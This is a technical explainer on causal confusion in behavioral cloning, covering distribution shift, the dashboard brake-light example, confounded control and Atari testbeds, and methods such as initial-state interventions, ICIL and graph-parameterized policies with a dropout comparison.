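# Identifying the inputs an expert responds to in imitation learning

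## How a cloned policy comes to depend on the wrong inputs

Imitation learning builds a controller from recordings of good behavior. An expert, which may be a human driver or an existing program, performs a task while a log records what the expert observed and did at each moment. A learning algorithm then fits a policy, a function from observations to actions, to that log. The simplest form, behavioral cloning, is ordinary supervised learning in which the policy learns to predict the expert's action from the observation. The approach dates from the 1960s. It needs no reward function and no trial and error in the environment, and with careful engineering it has produced good results in driving and robotics.

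A cloned policy can predict the expert's actions very well and still act badly. One form of this failure is called causal confusion, in which the policy learns to rely on something that merely accompanies the expert's actions in the recordings, such as a trace of the expert's previous action. That correlation may no longer hold once the policy takes over from the expert.

### Distribution shift

Supervised learning normally assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Imitation breaks the assumption, because each action helps to decide what the policy will observe next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose that a clone π disagrees with the expert π* with probability ε on the states that the expert visits, and that a run lasts T steps, each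 costing between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Roughly, the square arises because the chance of at least one disagreement in T steps is at most about Tε, and after a disagreement the clone may reach states the demonstrations don't cover and be wrong for all the remaining steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows an extra cost of 10. If errors did not lead to further errors, the figure would be 0.1. The bound is tight in the sense that on some problems the extra cost grows with the square of T.

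Researchers use the term distribution shift, or covariate shift, for this mismatch between the states in the demonstrations and the states that a policy reaches. Ross and colleagues also proposed what became the standard remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation). The clone acts, the expert labels the states the clone reached with the actions the expert would have taken there, the labeled states join the training data, and the cycle repeats. The extra cost then grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert can recover quickly from a mistake. The drawback is that an expert has to stay available to label whatever states turn up.

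This account does not distinguish between inputs. An error caused by a blurred pedestrian counts the same as one caused by a misleading lamp.

### The brake light on the dashboard

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, argued that distribution shift often causes harm through particular inputs. They illustrated this with two neural networks that learn to drive from camera images. Model A receives images of the windshield and dashboard, and model B, which has the same architecture, receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss, but only model B drives well on the road.

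The dashboard has an indicator that lights up as soon as the driver presses the brake. Braking lasts for many frames, so the light is already on in most of the recorded frames where the driver is braking. The rule "brake when the light is on" therefore fits the recordings almost perfectly. But the light is an effect of braking. When model A drives by this rule, it never starts to brake, because the light stays off until the brake is pressed.

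Oddly, model A does worse than model B even though it has strictly more information. De Haan and colleagues treat this as the telltale symptom of the problem, which they call causal misidentification in the 2019 text. In the 2018 workshop version, they distinguish it from two more familiar problems. It is not overfitting, in which a large model memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones from the same source, because model A does well on new recordings. Nor do the extra pixels make optimization harder, because the effect appears even when both models reach the same training error.

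### Which arrows lead to the expert's action

We can make the argument precise with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. At time t, the observation is a list of n inputs, Xₜ = [X₁, …, Xₙ], and the expert's action is Aₜ. We assume for now that each input carries one separate factor, such as a pedestrian's position or the state of the brake light.

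De Haan and colleagues write the previous observation and action together as Zₜ = [Xₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁]. In their causal graph, arrows run from Zₜ to every current input, because the current state of the world depends on the previous state and action. Arrows also run from some of the current inputs to the expert's action Aₜ. These inputs are causes, meaning that changing one of them alone can change the action. The rest are nuisance inputs, which don't influence the expert but may correlate with the expert's action because Zₜ affects both.

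The brake light, which reflects the driver's previous action, is a nuisance input in this sense. A pedestrian in the road made the driver brake a moment ago, which switched on the light, and the same pedestrian is usually still there and still makes the driver brake.

The learner does not know which inputs cause the expert's actions. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes the setting as one where the learner observes the inputs to the expert's policy but not the mechanism that turns some of them into actions.

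### Seeing an input and setting it

Intervening on a variable X means setting it to a chosen value x instead of observing the value it takes, and is usually written do(X = x). In a functional causal model, every variable is a function of its causes plus some noise. An intervention replaces the variable's function with the chosen value, which removes all the arrows into it and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

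An invented example shows how much seeing the light on can differ from setting it on. In 1,000 frames of driving, the driver brakes ten times, for twenty frames each time, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The light is on in 200 frames. The driver is still braking in 190 of them and has just let go in the other ten, so p(brake | light on) = 0.95. The light is off in 800 frames, and the driver starts to brake in ten of them, so p(brake | light off) = 0.0125. For someone who only observes the light, it is therefore excellent evidence of whether the driver is braking.

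If a mechanic wires the light to a separate switch and flips it at random, the driver ignores the light and still brakes in 200 of 1,000 frames. Both p(brake | do(light on)) and p(brake | do(light off)) are therefore 0.2, so the light has no influence on the driver's braking, even though the two were correlated in the recordings.

De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy with the correct p(A | do(X)) is robust to distribution shift in X, because one can model any such shift as an intervention on X. They also prove that if a learner agrees with the expert on p(A | do(X)) for every observation and action, and every arrow in the learner's graph affects its action, then the two have the same causal graph.

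The difference between p(A | X) and p(A | do(X)) is clear for a single input like the light, but less clear for the whole list of inputs. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) object that Zₜ is fully observed in the 2019 experiments, so there is no hidden common cause and the two quantities are equal for the complete observation. With unlimited data covering every state, plain behavioral cloning would recover the expert's policy. They blame finite data, or a policy class too narrow to contain the expert, and think causality has little to do with the failure.

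The objection is right about the probabilities. But the recordings almost never include a lit brake light with an empty road ahead, or a light that stays dark for several seconds with a pedestrian ahead, so the data barely constrain p(A | X) for these combinations. "Follow the light" and "follow the road" agree in nearly all the situations the expert encountered, and differ in those that an intervention or a clone's own mistake would produce. So one can accept the diagnosis of Spencer and colleagues and still need to know which inputs the expert was using.

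The problem is worse when the expert acted on something the policy cannot see. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden common cause would hurt performance even with infinite data. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses a problem of this kind. It seeks to determine how the expert's action would change if one set the current state, and notes that ordinary conditional probabilities do not answer this when a recorded variable carries traces of a hidden context. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) retells the brake-light story in this form, with the road hazard as the hidden factor that makes the driver brake and also switches on the light. In the original version, the hazard is visible through the windshield, so the problem is to choose among visible inputs rather than to compensate for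 a missing one.

The same notation can express a test of a policy's robustness. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) calls a policy robust if, with the causes held fixed, setting the nuisance inputs to any other values does not change its distribution over actions. A policy that always outputs the same action also passes this test, as the paper notes, so robustness alone is of little use.

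### The confounded testbeds

To test whether real training runs go wrong in the way the dashboard thought experiment suggests, De Haan and colleagues added a nuisance input, the previous action, to five standard control tasks. This input corresponds to the brake light. In many control tasks good actions vary smoothly over time, so the previous action strongly predicts the next.

Each task comes in two conditions.

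| Task | Original condition | Confounded condition |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar: get an underpowered car up a hill | position, velocity, one random number | position, velocity, previous action |
| Hopper: keep a simulated one-legged robot hopping forward | 11 readings of the robot's state, plus random noise | the same 11 readings, plus three numbers for the previous action |
| Pong, Enduro and UpNDown: Atari video games | two consecutive frames of the game | the same frames, with a symbol for the previous action drawn on the image |

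The networks in the two conditions have the same architecture and train on the same demonstrations, which come from experts the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The learner gets no indication of which slot in the list, or which spot on the image, holds the previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, the random numbers also keep the two inputs the same length, so a gap in performance cannot come from one network simply having an extra input.

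In the MountainCar code released with *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, the expert receives only position and velocity, while the clone also receives a third number representing a previous action. This is a nuisance input by design, because the expert never uses it. The number is the expert's last action during training, one of three possible moves, but the clone's own last action when the clone runs. This change is a simple example of distribution shift. In the original condition, by contrast, the third number is a random move in both training and use, so the policy gains nothing by using it.

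All the policies reached near-zero error on validation data (expert observations and actions held back from training). In the original condition, reward rose towards the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, but in the confounded condition the policy either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same level or never reached it. In Pong, the confounded policy had a lower validation loss than the original one but still earned less reward when it played.

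The workshop version reports the same reversal for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. The confounded policy did not improve there between 100 and 300,000 training samples, while in MountainCar and Hopper it improved slowly. If a shortage of data were the only problem, we would expect slow improvement. The Walker2d result does not refute Spencer and colleagues, because their claim concerns unlimited data with full coverage, but it suggests that collecting more demonstrations of the same kind can be a poor way to reach that coverage.

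An independent rerun by Banayeeanzade and colleagues gives a better idea of the size of the effect. They recorded people playing 15 Atari games, trained eight clones per game in each condition, and evaluated each clone with 100 random seeds. Average scores were lower in the confounded condition in all 15 games, with a median drop of about 26 percent. The score fell by about 1 percent in Freeway (22.43 to 22.14), 9 percent in Enduro (318.7 to 291.0), 25 percent in UpNDown (5,661.5 to 4,270.2), and 64 percent in DemonAttack (733.9 to 263.2). The direction of the effect looks dependable in this kind of set-up, but its size depends heavily on the game.

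The researchers planted the nuisance input themselves, so it is unclear how often the problem arises in practice. A referee, whose report NeurIPS published with *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), asked whether it arises mostly because people append previous actions to the input. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), which named the 2019 method CCIL, notes that CCIL's results come from simplified environments where the nuisance input was added explicitly. But it also describes a natural and widespread form, the copycat problem, in which a policy receives a history of observations and the previous action becomes the nuisance input. Driving policies that do worse with history than without it fit that description. Other inputs can cause the problem too. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*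 (2021) reports Pong clones that relied on the scoreboard, which is part of the ordinary game.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot expose the fault

Researchers normally check a supervised model by measuring its accuracy on examples it has not trained on. In behavioral cloning, those examples also come from the expert, so the nuisance input is as informative in them as it was during training.

In the 1,000 invented frames, a policy that brakes exactly when the light is on agrees with the driver in 190 frames with the light on and 790 with it off, or 98 percent of the total. It would again score about 98 percent on new recordings of the same driver. A second policy, which bases its braking on the road and errs at random in 3 percent of frames, scores 97 percent and so ranks below the first.

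When the policy that relies on the brake light drives, it starts with the light off and never brakes. If some disturbance makes it brake once, it never releases the brake. The policy that relies on the view of the road makes occasional errors but usually corrects them in the next frame. The first policy made only twenty errors on the driver's recorded frames, but they included every frame in which the driver began or stopped braking. An error rate averaged over all frames doesn't show this.

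Spencer and colleagues describe the sticking brake as latching, and note that researchers had reported it in self-driving systems well before the causal account. A mistaken action enters the next observation, where it counts as strong evidence for repeating the mistake. They explain that the learner's small prediction error becomes concentrated in an unlucky way, because the features that best predict the expert's actions can also create feedback.

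A larger validation set from the same expert would not help separate the two policies, because that requires situations in which the light and the road indicate different actions, and an expert who drives undisturbed encounters very few. DAgger collects such situations by letting the clone drive and asking the expert for labels. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) argues that methods aimed at covariate shift change where the imitation loss is evaluated, but not which observations the policy uses to predict the action.

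Two further methods work on the inputs directly. One searches for the inputs that cause the expert's actions. It represents them as an unknown graph and chooses among candidate graphs by running policies or querying the expert. The other, regularization, trains the policy so that no single input can dominate, without identifying the graph. Examples include hiding features or whole objects at random and guiding the network towards the places where the expert looked.

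## What demonstrations and varied starting states can reveal

Demonstrations alone generally cannot identify which inputs cause the expert's actions, because different causal graphs can produce the same data. Inferring the causes from demonstrations would otherwise be the easiest approach, since nobody would have to run an unfinished policy or call the expert back. Some methods make progress by adding an assumption or by controlling how each demonstration starts.

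### Matching the expert under every intervention

Proposition 1 of de Haan and colleagues is the result, mentioned earlier, that a learner can match the expert under every intervention only if it has the expert's causal graph. Write G* for the expert's graph and Ĝ for the learner's. Suppose that the learner's model is faithful, and that for every observation X and every action A

p_G*(A | do(X)) = p_Ĝ(A | do(X)).

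Then Ĝ = G*.

A model is faithful if its variables are independent only where its graph implies they are. Without this condition, a network could take the brake light as an input and multiply it by zero. It would respond to every intervention exactly as the expert does, but its graph would have an arrow that the expert's graph lacks.

The proof is short. Intervening on X removes the arrows from the past Z to the inputs, so an input Xᵢ can then be related to the action only through an arrow of its own. For any graph G, let I_G be the set of inputs that are independent of the action after this change. Inputs without an arrow belong to I_G because no path connects them to the action, and faithfulness keeps all the others out. I_G is therefore exactly the set of nuisance inputs. Two models that respond identically to every intervention have the same independencies, so I_G* = I_Ĝ, and two graphs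 with the same nuisance inputs have the same arrows. (The argument needs the expert's model to be faithful as well.)

A set of demonstrations cannot establish the premise, which requires the clone and the expert to agree exactly on every observation, because recorded frames cover only the places where the expert went. The proposition also doesn't give a sufficient number of demonstrations or cover approximate agreement. For example, a clone whose chance of braking rises by one in a thousand when the light comes on has the wrong graph but drives almost exactly like the expert.

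### Conditional independence and deterministic dynamics

Causal discovery methods infer a causal graph from data. Many of them, including the widely used PC algorithm, rely on conditional-independence tests, which check whether two variables are still related among cases that share the same value of a third. The PC algorithm runs a series of these tests and keeps the graphs whose implied independencies match those found in the data.

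In imitation learning, one can test whether an input Xᵢ is related to the action A among moments with the same past Z. Holding Z fixed removes the association between the brake light and braking that comes from their common cause. If the model is faithful, Xᵢ is a cause of A exactly when it is still dependent on A given Z.

De Haan and colleagues tried this on demonstrations from the confounded version of MountainCar, where position and velocity are the causes of the expert's action and the previous action is the nuisance input. They estimated the mutual information between each input and the expert's action. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent.

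| Input | Information about the action (bits) | The same, given the past (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Nuisance input | 0.654 | 0.027 |

Ranking the inputs by how much information they give about the action would not work, because the nuisance input ranks above one of the causes. Conditioning on the past doesn't help either, because all three values drop almost to zero, as if the expert responded to none of the inputs. The nuisance input also has the largest remaining value, so any threshold low enough to retain a cause would retain the nuisance input too.

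The test fails because MountainCar is deterministic. The simulator computes the next position and velocity exactly from the current position, velocity and action, so Z already determines the current inputs, and observing them adds no information. The independence is real, but it comes from the dynamics rather than a missing arrow in the causal graph, which violates faithfulness. The small remaining values in the last column are presumably estimation error, since the past determines all three inputs.

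The past often determines inputs in this way. If a robot has to reach a particular goal, the goal is part of its input and stays the same from one step to the next, so the past determines it. The test would therefore discard the goal, even though the expert's behavior depends on it. Fixed parts of a camera image, such as the frame of the car, are also predictable from the past. De Haan and colleagues conclude that passive causal discovery cannot be applied here and that finding the causal graph requires interventions. They fit a probability distribution over graphs to the demonstrations, but used it only as a starting point for interventions.

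Their argument is convincing for tests that condition on the past. But one can also condition on the other current inputs, and check whether the light helps to predict braking among frames with the same view of the road. Suppose that in the 1,000 invented frames of driving, the driver brakes exactly when there is a hazard ahead. The light fails to match the road in only twenty frames, ten with the light on and a clear road, and ten with the light off and a hazard ahead. In all twenty, the driver's braking matches the road. If each input came as an accurate yes-or-no reading, those twenty frames would be enough to identify the cause. But a network that has to recognize hazards in camera images may misread at least that many frames, and the light will then seem to add useful information. The obstacle is limited data and imperfect perception, much as Spencer and colleagues argued.

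### Reweighting the demonstrations

Another approach gives the rare, informative frames more weight. Causally regularized logistic regression (CRLR) analyzes each input in turn as if it were a medical treatment, with the other inputs as possible confounders. It looks for weights on the training examples that make the other inputs similar whether the treated input is on or off, and fits a classifier to the weighted data.

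In the invented frames, we could weight the data so that hazards make up 20 percent of it whether the light is on or off. With the light on, each of the ten clear-road frames would need 76 times the weight of a hazard frame. With the light off, each of the ten hazard frames would need about 20 times the weight of a clear-road frame. In the weighted data, the driver brakes 20 percent of the time whatever the light shows, just as when the mechanic flipped the light at random. But the result depends heavily on those twenty frames. Without them, no weights would work, so CRLR in effect assumes that the demonstrations contain enough unusual combinations to compare.

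*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* tests CRLR on Atari games. The original method accepts only yes-or-no features, so the researchers wrote a version for features with many possible values. They compressed each image into a grid of discrete codes using a vector-quantized variational autoencoder, a network that rebuilds images from a fixed codebook, here with 512 entries. They then trained the policy and the example weights alternately.

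CRLR performed much worse than plain behavioral cloning. Over 27 confounded games, CRLR had a mean human-normalized score of −45.9 percent and a median of −1.5 percent, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human reference is 100. Behavioral cloning had a mean of 73.2 percent and a median of 44.1 percent. CRLR scored zero in seven games and lost every point in Pong, though it had the best score of the eight methods compared in Asterix and ChopperCommand. In Asterix, all eight training runs ended with the same average score, which suggests that the policy did nearly the same thing whatever was on the screen.

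CRLR did just as badly on the original games, with a mean of −45.4 percent, so the added display of the previous action did not cause its failure. The result therefore doesn't show that observational methods fail in general. The image encoder can explain only part of the failure, since plain cloning on top of a fixed encoder of the same kind still averaged 41.3 percent on eight of the confounded games. The balancing step is a more likely cause. With up to 512 codes at every position in the grid, most combinations never occur in the demonstrations, and weights cannot balance examples that don't exist. The paper presents the result as a sign of how difficult causal inference from images is.

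### Demonstrations from several environments

If all the demonstrations come from one setting, the relationship between the brake light and braking is always the same. Demonstrations from a second setting, where the relationship is different, can help separate them. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) introduces ICIL, a method based on this idea. ICIL uses no rewards, expert queries or trial runs, but it needs demonstrations from at least two training environments, labeled by environment.

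Bica and colleagues' method assumes that an observation x in environment e is an invertible mixture x = q(s, ηᵉ), where s contains the causes of the expert's action and ηᵉ is noise the expert ignores. The distribution of s and the expert's response to it must be the same in every environment, and the environments must differ only through interventions on nuisance inputs. The method also assumes that the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, and that the observations include everything that affects the expert.

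ICIL trains one encoder, shared by all environments, to extract s, and a separate encoder for each environment to extract the noise. It also trains a classifier to identify the environment from s, while training the shared encoder to prevent this. Other terms in the loss push s and the noise to be independent and require the two together to predict the next observation. The policy receives only s. To limit compounding errors without running the policy, a final term penalizes actions that, according to the learned dynamics, would lead to observations unlike the expert's.

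In three control tasks, Acrobot, CartPole and LunarLander, Bica and colleagues added nuisance inputs that were multiples of some of the real state variables. The multiplier was 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and a random number between −1 and 1 in the test environment. In the Atari game BeamRider, they rotated the training images by 10 degrees to the left or right and kept the test images upright. With 1 to 20 demonstrations per training environment, ICIL consistently earned higher returns in the test environment than the eight methods they compared it with.

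They also trained policies on intensive-care records to predict when clinicians put a patient on a ventilator. The added inputs matched the clinician's action with probability 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training environments and 0.8 in the test environment. ICIL agreed with the clinicians in 85.5 percent of test cases, compared with 78.3 percent for behavioral cloning and 79.4 percent for the best of the other methods. None of these policies treated a patient, so the figures measure agreement with recorded decisions. They are still more informative than ordinary held-out accuracy, because the relationship between the added inputs and the clinician's action changed between training and testing.

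In practice, it is hard to know whether the environments differ in the right way. Two real hospitals may differ in how ill their patients are as well as in irrelevant details. The classifier could then recognize the hospital from the severity of illness, and training would push severity out of s even though doctors act on it. A fleet of identical cars has the opposite problem, because their brake lights all work the same way and provide no contrast. Neither problem could arise by accident in the experiments, because the researchers designed the differences.

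### Choosing where each demonstration starts

An experimenter who can still collect new demonstrations can create a contrast between runs by choosing each run's starting state. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) draw this state at random, let the expert act, and use the results to decide which inputs to mask (hide from the policy). Their method does not require querying the expert about further states, measuring rewards, or knowing the causal graph.

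At later steps of a run, almost all variables are correlated because they depend on the same earlier states and actions. The first step has no recorded past, so the only possible common cause is the unrecorded randomness that set up the scene, which Pfrommer and colleagues denote by W. Choosing the initial state at random removes the causal arrow from W to that state.

The method separates the state S, a short list of physical quantities such as the position and speed of a cart, from the inputs O that the policy receives. The inputs are the coordinates produced by a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it, with a penalty that encourages each number to carry a separate factor of variation. For state variable i, input j, action component k and time step t, define

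D(i, j, k, t) = (S₁ᵢ and O₁ⱼ are dependent) and (S₁ᵢ and Aₜₖ are dependent).

Input j counts as a potential cause of the action if D(i, j, k, t) is true for at least one combination of state variable i, action component k and step t from 1 to H. Otherwise, the algorithm masks the input. H is the reaction horizon, the time within which the expert is assumed to respond to what it observes.

For the car, an experimenter might start each run with a pedestrian at a random distance. The distance affects both how large the pedestrian appears in the image and whether the driver brakes over the next few steps, so the method keeps the pedestrian's apparent size as an input. The brake light in the first frame is unrelated to the distance or any other state variable, because the driver has not yet done anything. The method therefore masks the light throughout every run.

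Pfrommer and colleagues test for dependence with Hoeffding's D, a statistic that lies between −0.5 and 1 and is positive when two continuous variables are dependent. Each run contributes one pair of values, so N runs give N independent pairs. Because the encoder never separates the factors perfectly, they count two variables as dependent only if D exceeds a small positive threshold. Their CartPole experiment, with four state variables, three inputs, one action component and H = 3, requires 24 tests, each taking milliseconds.

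### What "conservative" means

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the algorithm is conservative, which means that it does not mask an input that influences the expert's action. The guarantee holds almost surely as the number of runs goes to infinity, provided that every possible starting state has a nonzero probability density. It relies on four numbered assumptions, along with the faithfulness of the original system:

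- The causal graph is the same at every time step, so that what the expert responds to at the start is also what it responds to later.
- The expert uses only inputs that carry information about the state.
- The expert responds to those inputs within H steps.
- The probability distributions are continuous, with bounded densities.

If the expert uses some input, the first and third assumptions ensure that its effect appears within H steps of the start. The second assumption ensures that some state variable influences that input and, through it, the action, so both dependencies in D should be present. Averaging over W could cancel them out, but the proof shows that this happens only for a negligible set of distributions of W. With enough runs, Hoeffding's test then detects both dependencies.

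Simulators with exact dynamics, including the CartPole simulator used in the experiments, don't strictly meet the technical requirement of continuous distributions. But determinism should do less harm here than it did in MountainCar, because the random starting state supplies variation that the test can use, and the test does not condition on the past.

Being conservative isn't enough to make the method useful, since an algorithm that masked nothing would also be conservative. The test can fail to mask nuisance inputs, particularly those that reflect the state. A pedestrian's shadow depends on where the pedestrian is, and the pedestrian's position affects braking, so the method would keep the shadow even if the driver never looked at it. Keeping the shadow is probably less harmful than keeping the brake light, because the shadow stays with the pedestrian no matter who is driving.

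### Results on CartPole and Reacher

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, using 64-by-64-pixel images. In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. A square in the corner of the image is green or red depending on the previous push. In Reacher, the policy moves a two-jointed arm towards a target, and the position of a red dot in the corner encodes the two previous joint torques. Since the first frame has no previous action, the researchers filled in a random one.

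| | CartPole | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs used to train the encoder | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Expert demonstrations | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Coordinates in the encoder | 3 | 12 |
| Steps per run | 100 | 200 |

They compared the masked policy with ordinary behavioral cloning and with a policy trained on images in which a person had covered the corner with a white square. All three used the same kind of network, and each result is an average over five training runs.

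In CartPole, the algorithm masked the one coordinate that carried the color of the square and kept the two that described the cart and pole. The masked policy had a much lower loss than ordinary cloning in both tasks, and in CartPole it came close to the policy with the corner covered by hand. A gap remained in Reacher, which Pfrommer and colleagues attribute to the encoder not fully separating the factors. If one coordinate mixes the red dot with the position of the arm, the algorithm can't mask the dot without also masking the arm's position.

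These results are encouraging, but the test conditions favored the method. Each task has a single nuisance display, added deliberately, and its value in the first frame is random by construction. The method also uses 1,000 or 2,000 expert demonstrations from assigned starting states. These are easy to collect when the expert is a control program, as it was here, but could be a lot of work for a person. The same demonstrations also train the final policy, though, so an experimenter who needed that many anyway would have little extra work.

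### When nobody can set the starting state

Experimenters often cannot choose the starting state, as with hospital records and old driving logs that have already been collected. The theorem also requires some probability on every state, including dangerous ones, but placing pedestrians at random in front of a moving car on a public road would be unacceptable. Finally, experimenters must know the values of the state variables at the start, which a simulator provides but a camera may not.

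One can run the same test on demonstrations with natural starting states. Under the faithfulness assumption it remains conservative, but it may mask fewer inputs. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough runs, setting the initial state masks every nuisance input that the test would mask without it. They also describe a class of systems in which it masks more, where W influences both the initial state and the nuisance input, so the two are correlated from the first frame. A driving log that begins in the middle of traffic is probably an example. When a pedestrian is already close in the first frame, the driver is often braking and the light is on, so the test would keep the light.

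A task that always starts in exactly the same state causes a worse failure. The starting state is then a constant, which is independent of everything, so D is false for every input and the algorithm masks them all, including the ones the expert uses.

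## Training one policy on every subset of inputs

Demonstrations usually fit several causal graphs, so a learner needs a way to try them out. De Haan and colleagues first train a single network to provide a policy for every possible graph. This training supplies the candidates for a later search but does not itself identify the causes.

### The graph-parameterized policy

Each of n inputs either is or isn't a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. De Haan and colleagues write a graph as a vector G of n zeros and ones, in which a one in position k stands for an arrow from input k to the action. The same vector works as a mask, because multiplying the observation by G sets every input without an arrow to zero. The policy for graph G is

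π_G(X) = f_φ([X ⊙ G, G]).

Here f_φ is a neural network with parameters φ, the symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and the square brackets join two vectors end to end. Training minimizes the average over the demonstrations of

E_G[ℓ(f_φ([X ⊙ G, G]), A)],

where the expectation gives all 2ⁿ masks equal probability. The loss ℓ is the squared error when actions are continuous, as in Hopper, and the cross-entropy when the policy chooses from a fixed set of moves, as in MountainCar and the Atari games.

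In MountainCar, with position, velocity and previous action as inputs, one training example works as follows:

1. Take a recorded observation, say position −0.5, velocity 0.02 and previous action 2, together with the move the expert made.
2. Flip a fair coin for each input. Suppose that the coins give G = (1, 0, 1).
3. Multiply the observation by the mask, which leaves (−0.5, 0, 2).
4. Append the mask, so that the network receives six numbers, (−0.5, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1).
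5. Compute the network's probabilities for the three possible moves, compare them with the expert's move, and adjust φ to reduce the loss.

In their released code, de Haan and colleagues draw a separate random mask for every example in a batch, so an example will probably get a different mask the next time it comes up. With the default settings, training makes 2,000 passes over 300 recorded examples, so the network is trained on each example about 250 times under each of the eight masks. When the policy runs in the environment, the mask stays fixed for the whole episode.

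The invented driving data illustrate the different policies in one network. Suppose the driver brakes exactly when there is a hazard ahead, the inputs accurately record the road and the brake light, and the network fits the 1,000 frames as well as possible.

| Mask (road, light) | Probability of braking under the trained policy |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2 in every frame |
| (1, 0) | 1 with a hazard ahead, 0 with a clear road |
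| (0, 1) | 0.95 with the light on, 0.0125 with the light off |
| (1, 1) | 1 with a hazard ahead, 0 with a clear road, whatever the light shows |

Each row gives the best prediction of the driver's action from the inputs that the mask keeps. The third policy is the one that never starts to brake, and the same network contains both it and the correct policy. The fourth is as good as the second only because the readings are accurate. If the network's readings of the road were sometimes wrong, the fourth policy would also depend on the light.

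### Why the network receives the mask as well

Without the appended mask, the network could not distinguish a hidden input from an input whose value is zero. In MountainCar, the code numbers the three moves 0, 1 and 2, so a hidden previous action would look the same as a previous action of 0. Velocity is also zero for a moment whenever the car stops on the slope and rolls back. The network's output would have to be the same whether the velocity was hidden or actually zero, so it would be a compromise between a policy that can see the velocity and one that can't.

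The trick comes from work on modeling images. *Neural Autoregressive Distribution Estimation* (2016) describes DeepNADE, a network that predicts any pixel of an image from any subset of the others, with the missing pixels set to zero. On black-and-white images of handwritten digits, appending the mask reduced the average negative log-likelihood of test images (lower is better) from 99.37 to 92.17 with one hidden layer and from 95.33 to 89.17 with two. Most digit images consist largely of pixels with the same value, so confusing "missing" with "zero" may hurt performance more there than in a control task. A control task with discrete inputs, such as the previous action in MountainCar, has the same ambiguity on a smaller scale.

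### One network in place of 2ⁿ

One alternative is to train a separate policy for each graph. This is easy for MountainCar, but the number of graphs doubles with each additional input. The last column below uses an illustrative training time of one minute per policy.

| Task | Inputs | Possible graphs | Time to train them separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 3 | 8 | 8 minutes |
| Hopper | 14 | 16,384 | 11 days |
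| Pong, Enduro | 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 2,000 years |
| UpNDown | 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 2 billion years |

For the Atari games, the inputs are the coordinates of a learned encoding of the image. Using individual pixels instead would make the count far larger still.

A single network can replace 2ⁿ separately trained ones because its objective is the average of their losses, one per graph. The mask identifies which loss applies, so a sufficiently flexible network can make every loss as small as a separate network would. It can also apply most of what it learns under one mask, such as how velocity affects the expert's action, to another.

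A network of limited size performs somewhat worse when it has to cover so many cases. In the digit experiments, a model with one hidden layer that always predicted the pixels in the same order scored 88.33. DeepNADE, which has to handle every order, scored a worse 92.17 with one hidden layer, but a second layer brought it to 89.17. The MountainCar code also uses a larger network for the graph-parameterized policy, with three hidden layers of 50 units where the ordinary clone has two, and trains it for twice as many epochs.

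### What ordinary dropout does instead

Hiding random inputs during training resembles dropout, a standard method for reducing overfitting. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) describe a form of dropout that removes a random selection of a network's units at each training step. This is meant to approximate the average prediction of many thinned networks, which would take too much computation to calculate directly. Feature dropout removes inputs rather than internal units. In both cases, the trained network runs with all its units and inputs.

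Feature dropout and the graph-parameterized policy train on the same random subsets of inputs. De Haan and colleagues then search the resulting mixture of policies for one graph, whereas they describe dropout as applying the mixture directly.

Suppose that in the demonstrations, a cause x₁ and a nuisance input x₂ both equal a number x with mean 0 and variance 1, and the expert's action is x. A linear policy w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ then fits the demonstrations perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Nothing in ordinary cloning favors the cause, so it could put all the weight on the nuisance input.

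Now drop each input with probability 0.5, and double it whenever it stays, so that its average contribution is unchanged. This rescaling is the usual practice. Each input then has a random multiplier, m₁ or m₂, that is 0 or 2 with equal probability and so has mean 1 and variance 1. The expected squared error is

E[(1 − w₁m₁ − w₂m₂)²] = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + w₂².

The first term on the right is the error of the average prediction, and the other two come from the variance of the multipliers. At the minimum, both derivatives are zero, so w₁ and w₂ both equal 1 − w₁ − w₂. The solution is w₁ = w₂ = 1/3, and the loss there is 1/3.

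Dropout has split the weight equally, so the nuisance input influences the action as much as the cause does. The correct policy, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, has a loss of 1, three times that of the equal weights. Relying on a single input increases the loss when that input is dropped half the time, and the increase is the same whether or not the input is a cause. The equal weights also add up to only 2/3, so with both inputs present the policy's actions are a third smaller than the expert's.

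The two weights remain equal at a lower dropout rate. If p is the probability of dropping an input, the factor in front of w₁² + w₂² becomes p/(1 − p), and both weights equal 1/(2 + p/(1 − p)). As p falls towards zero, each weight approaches 1/2.

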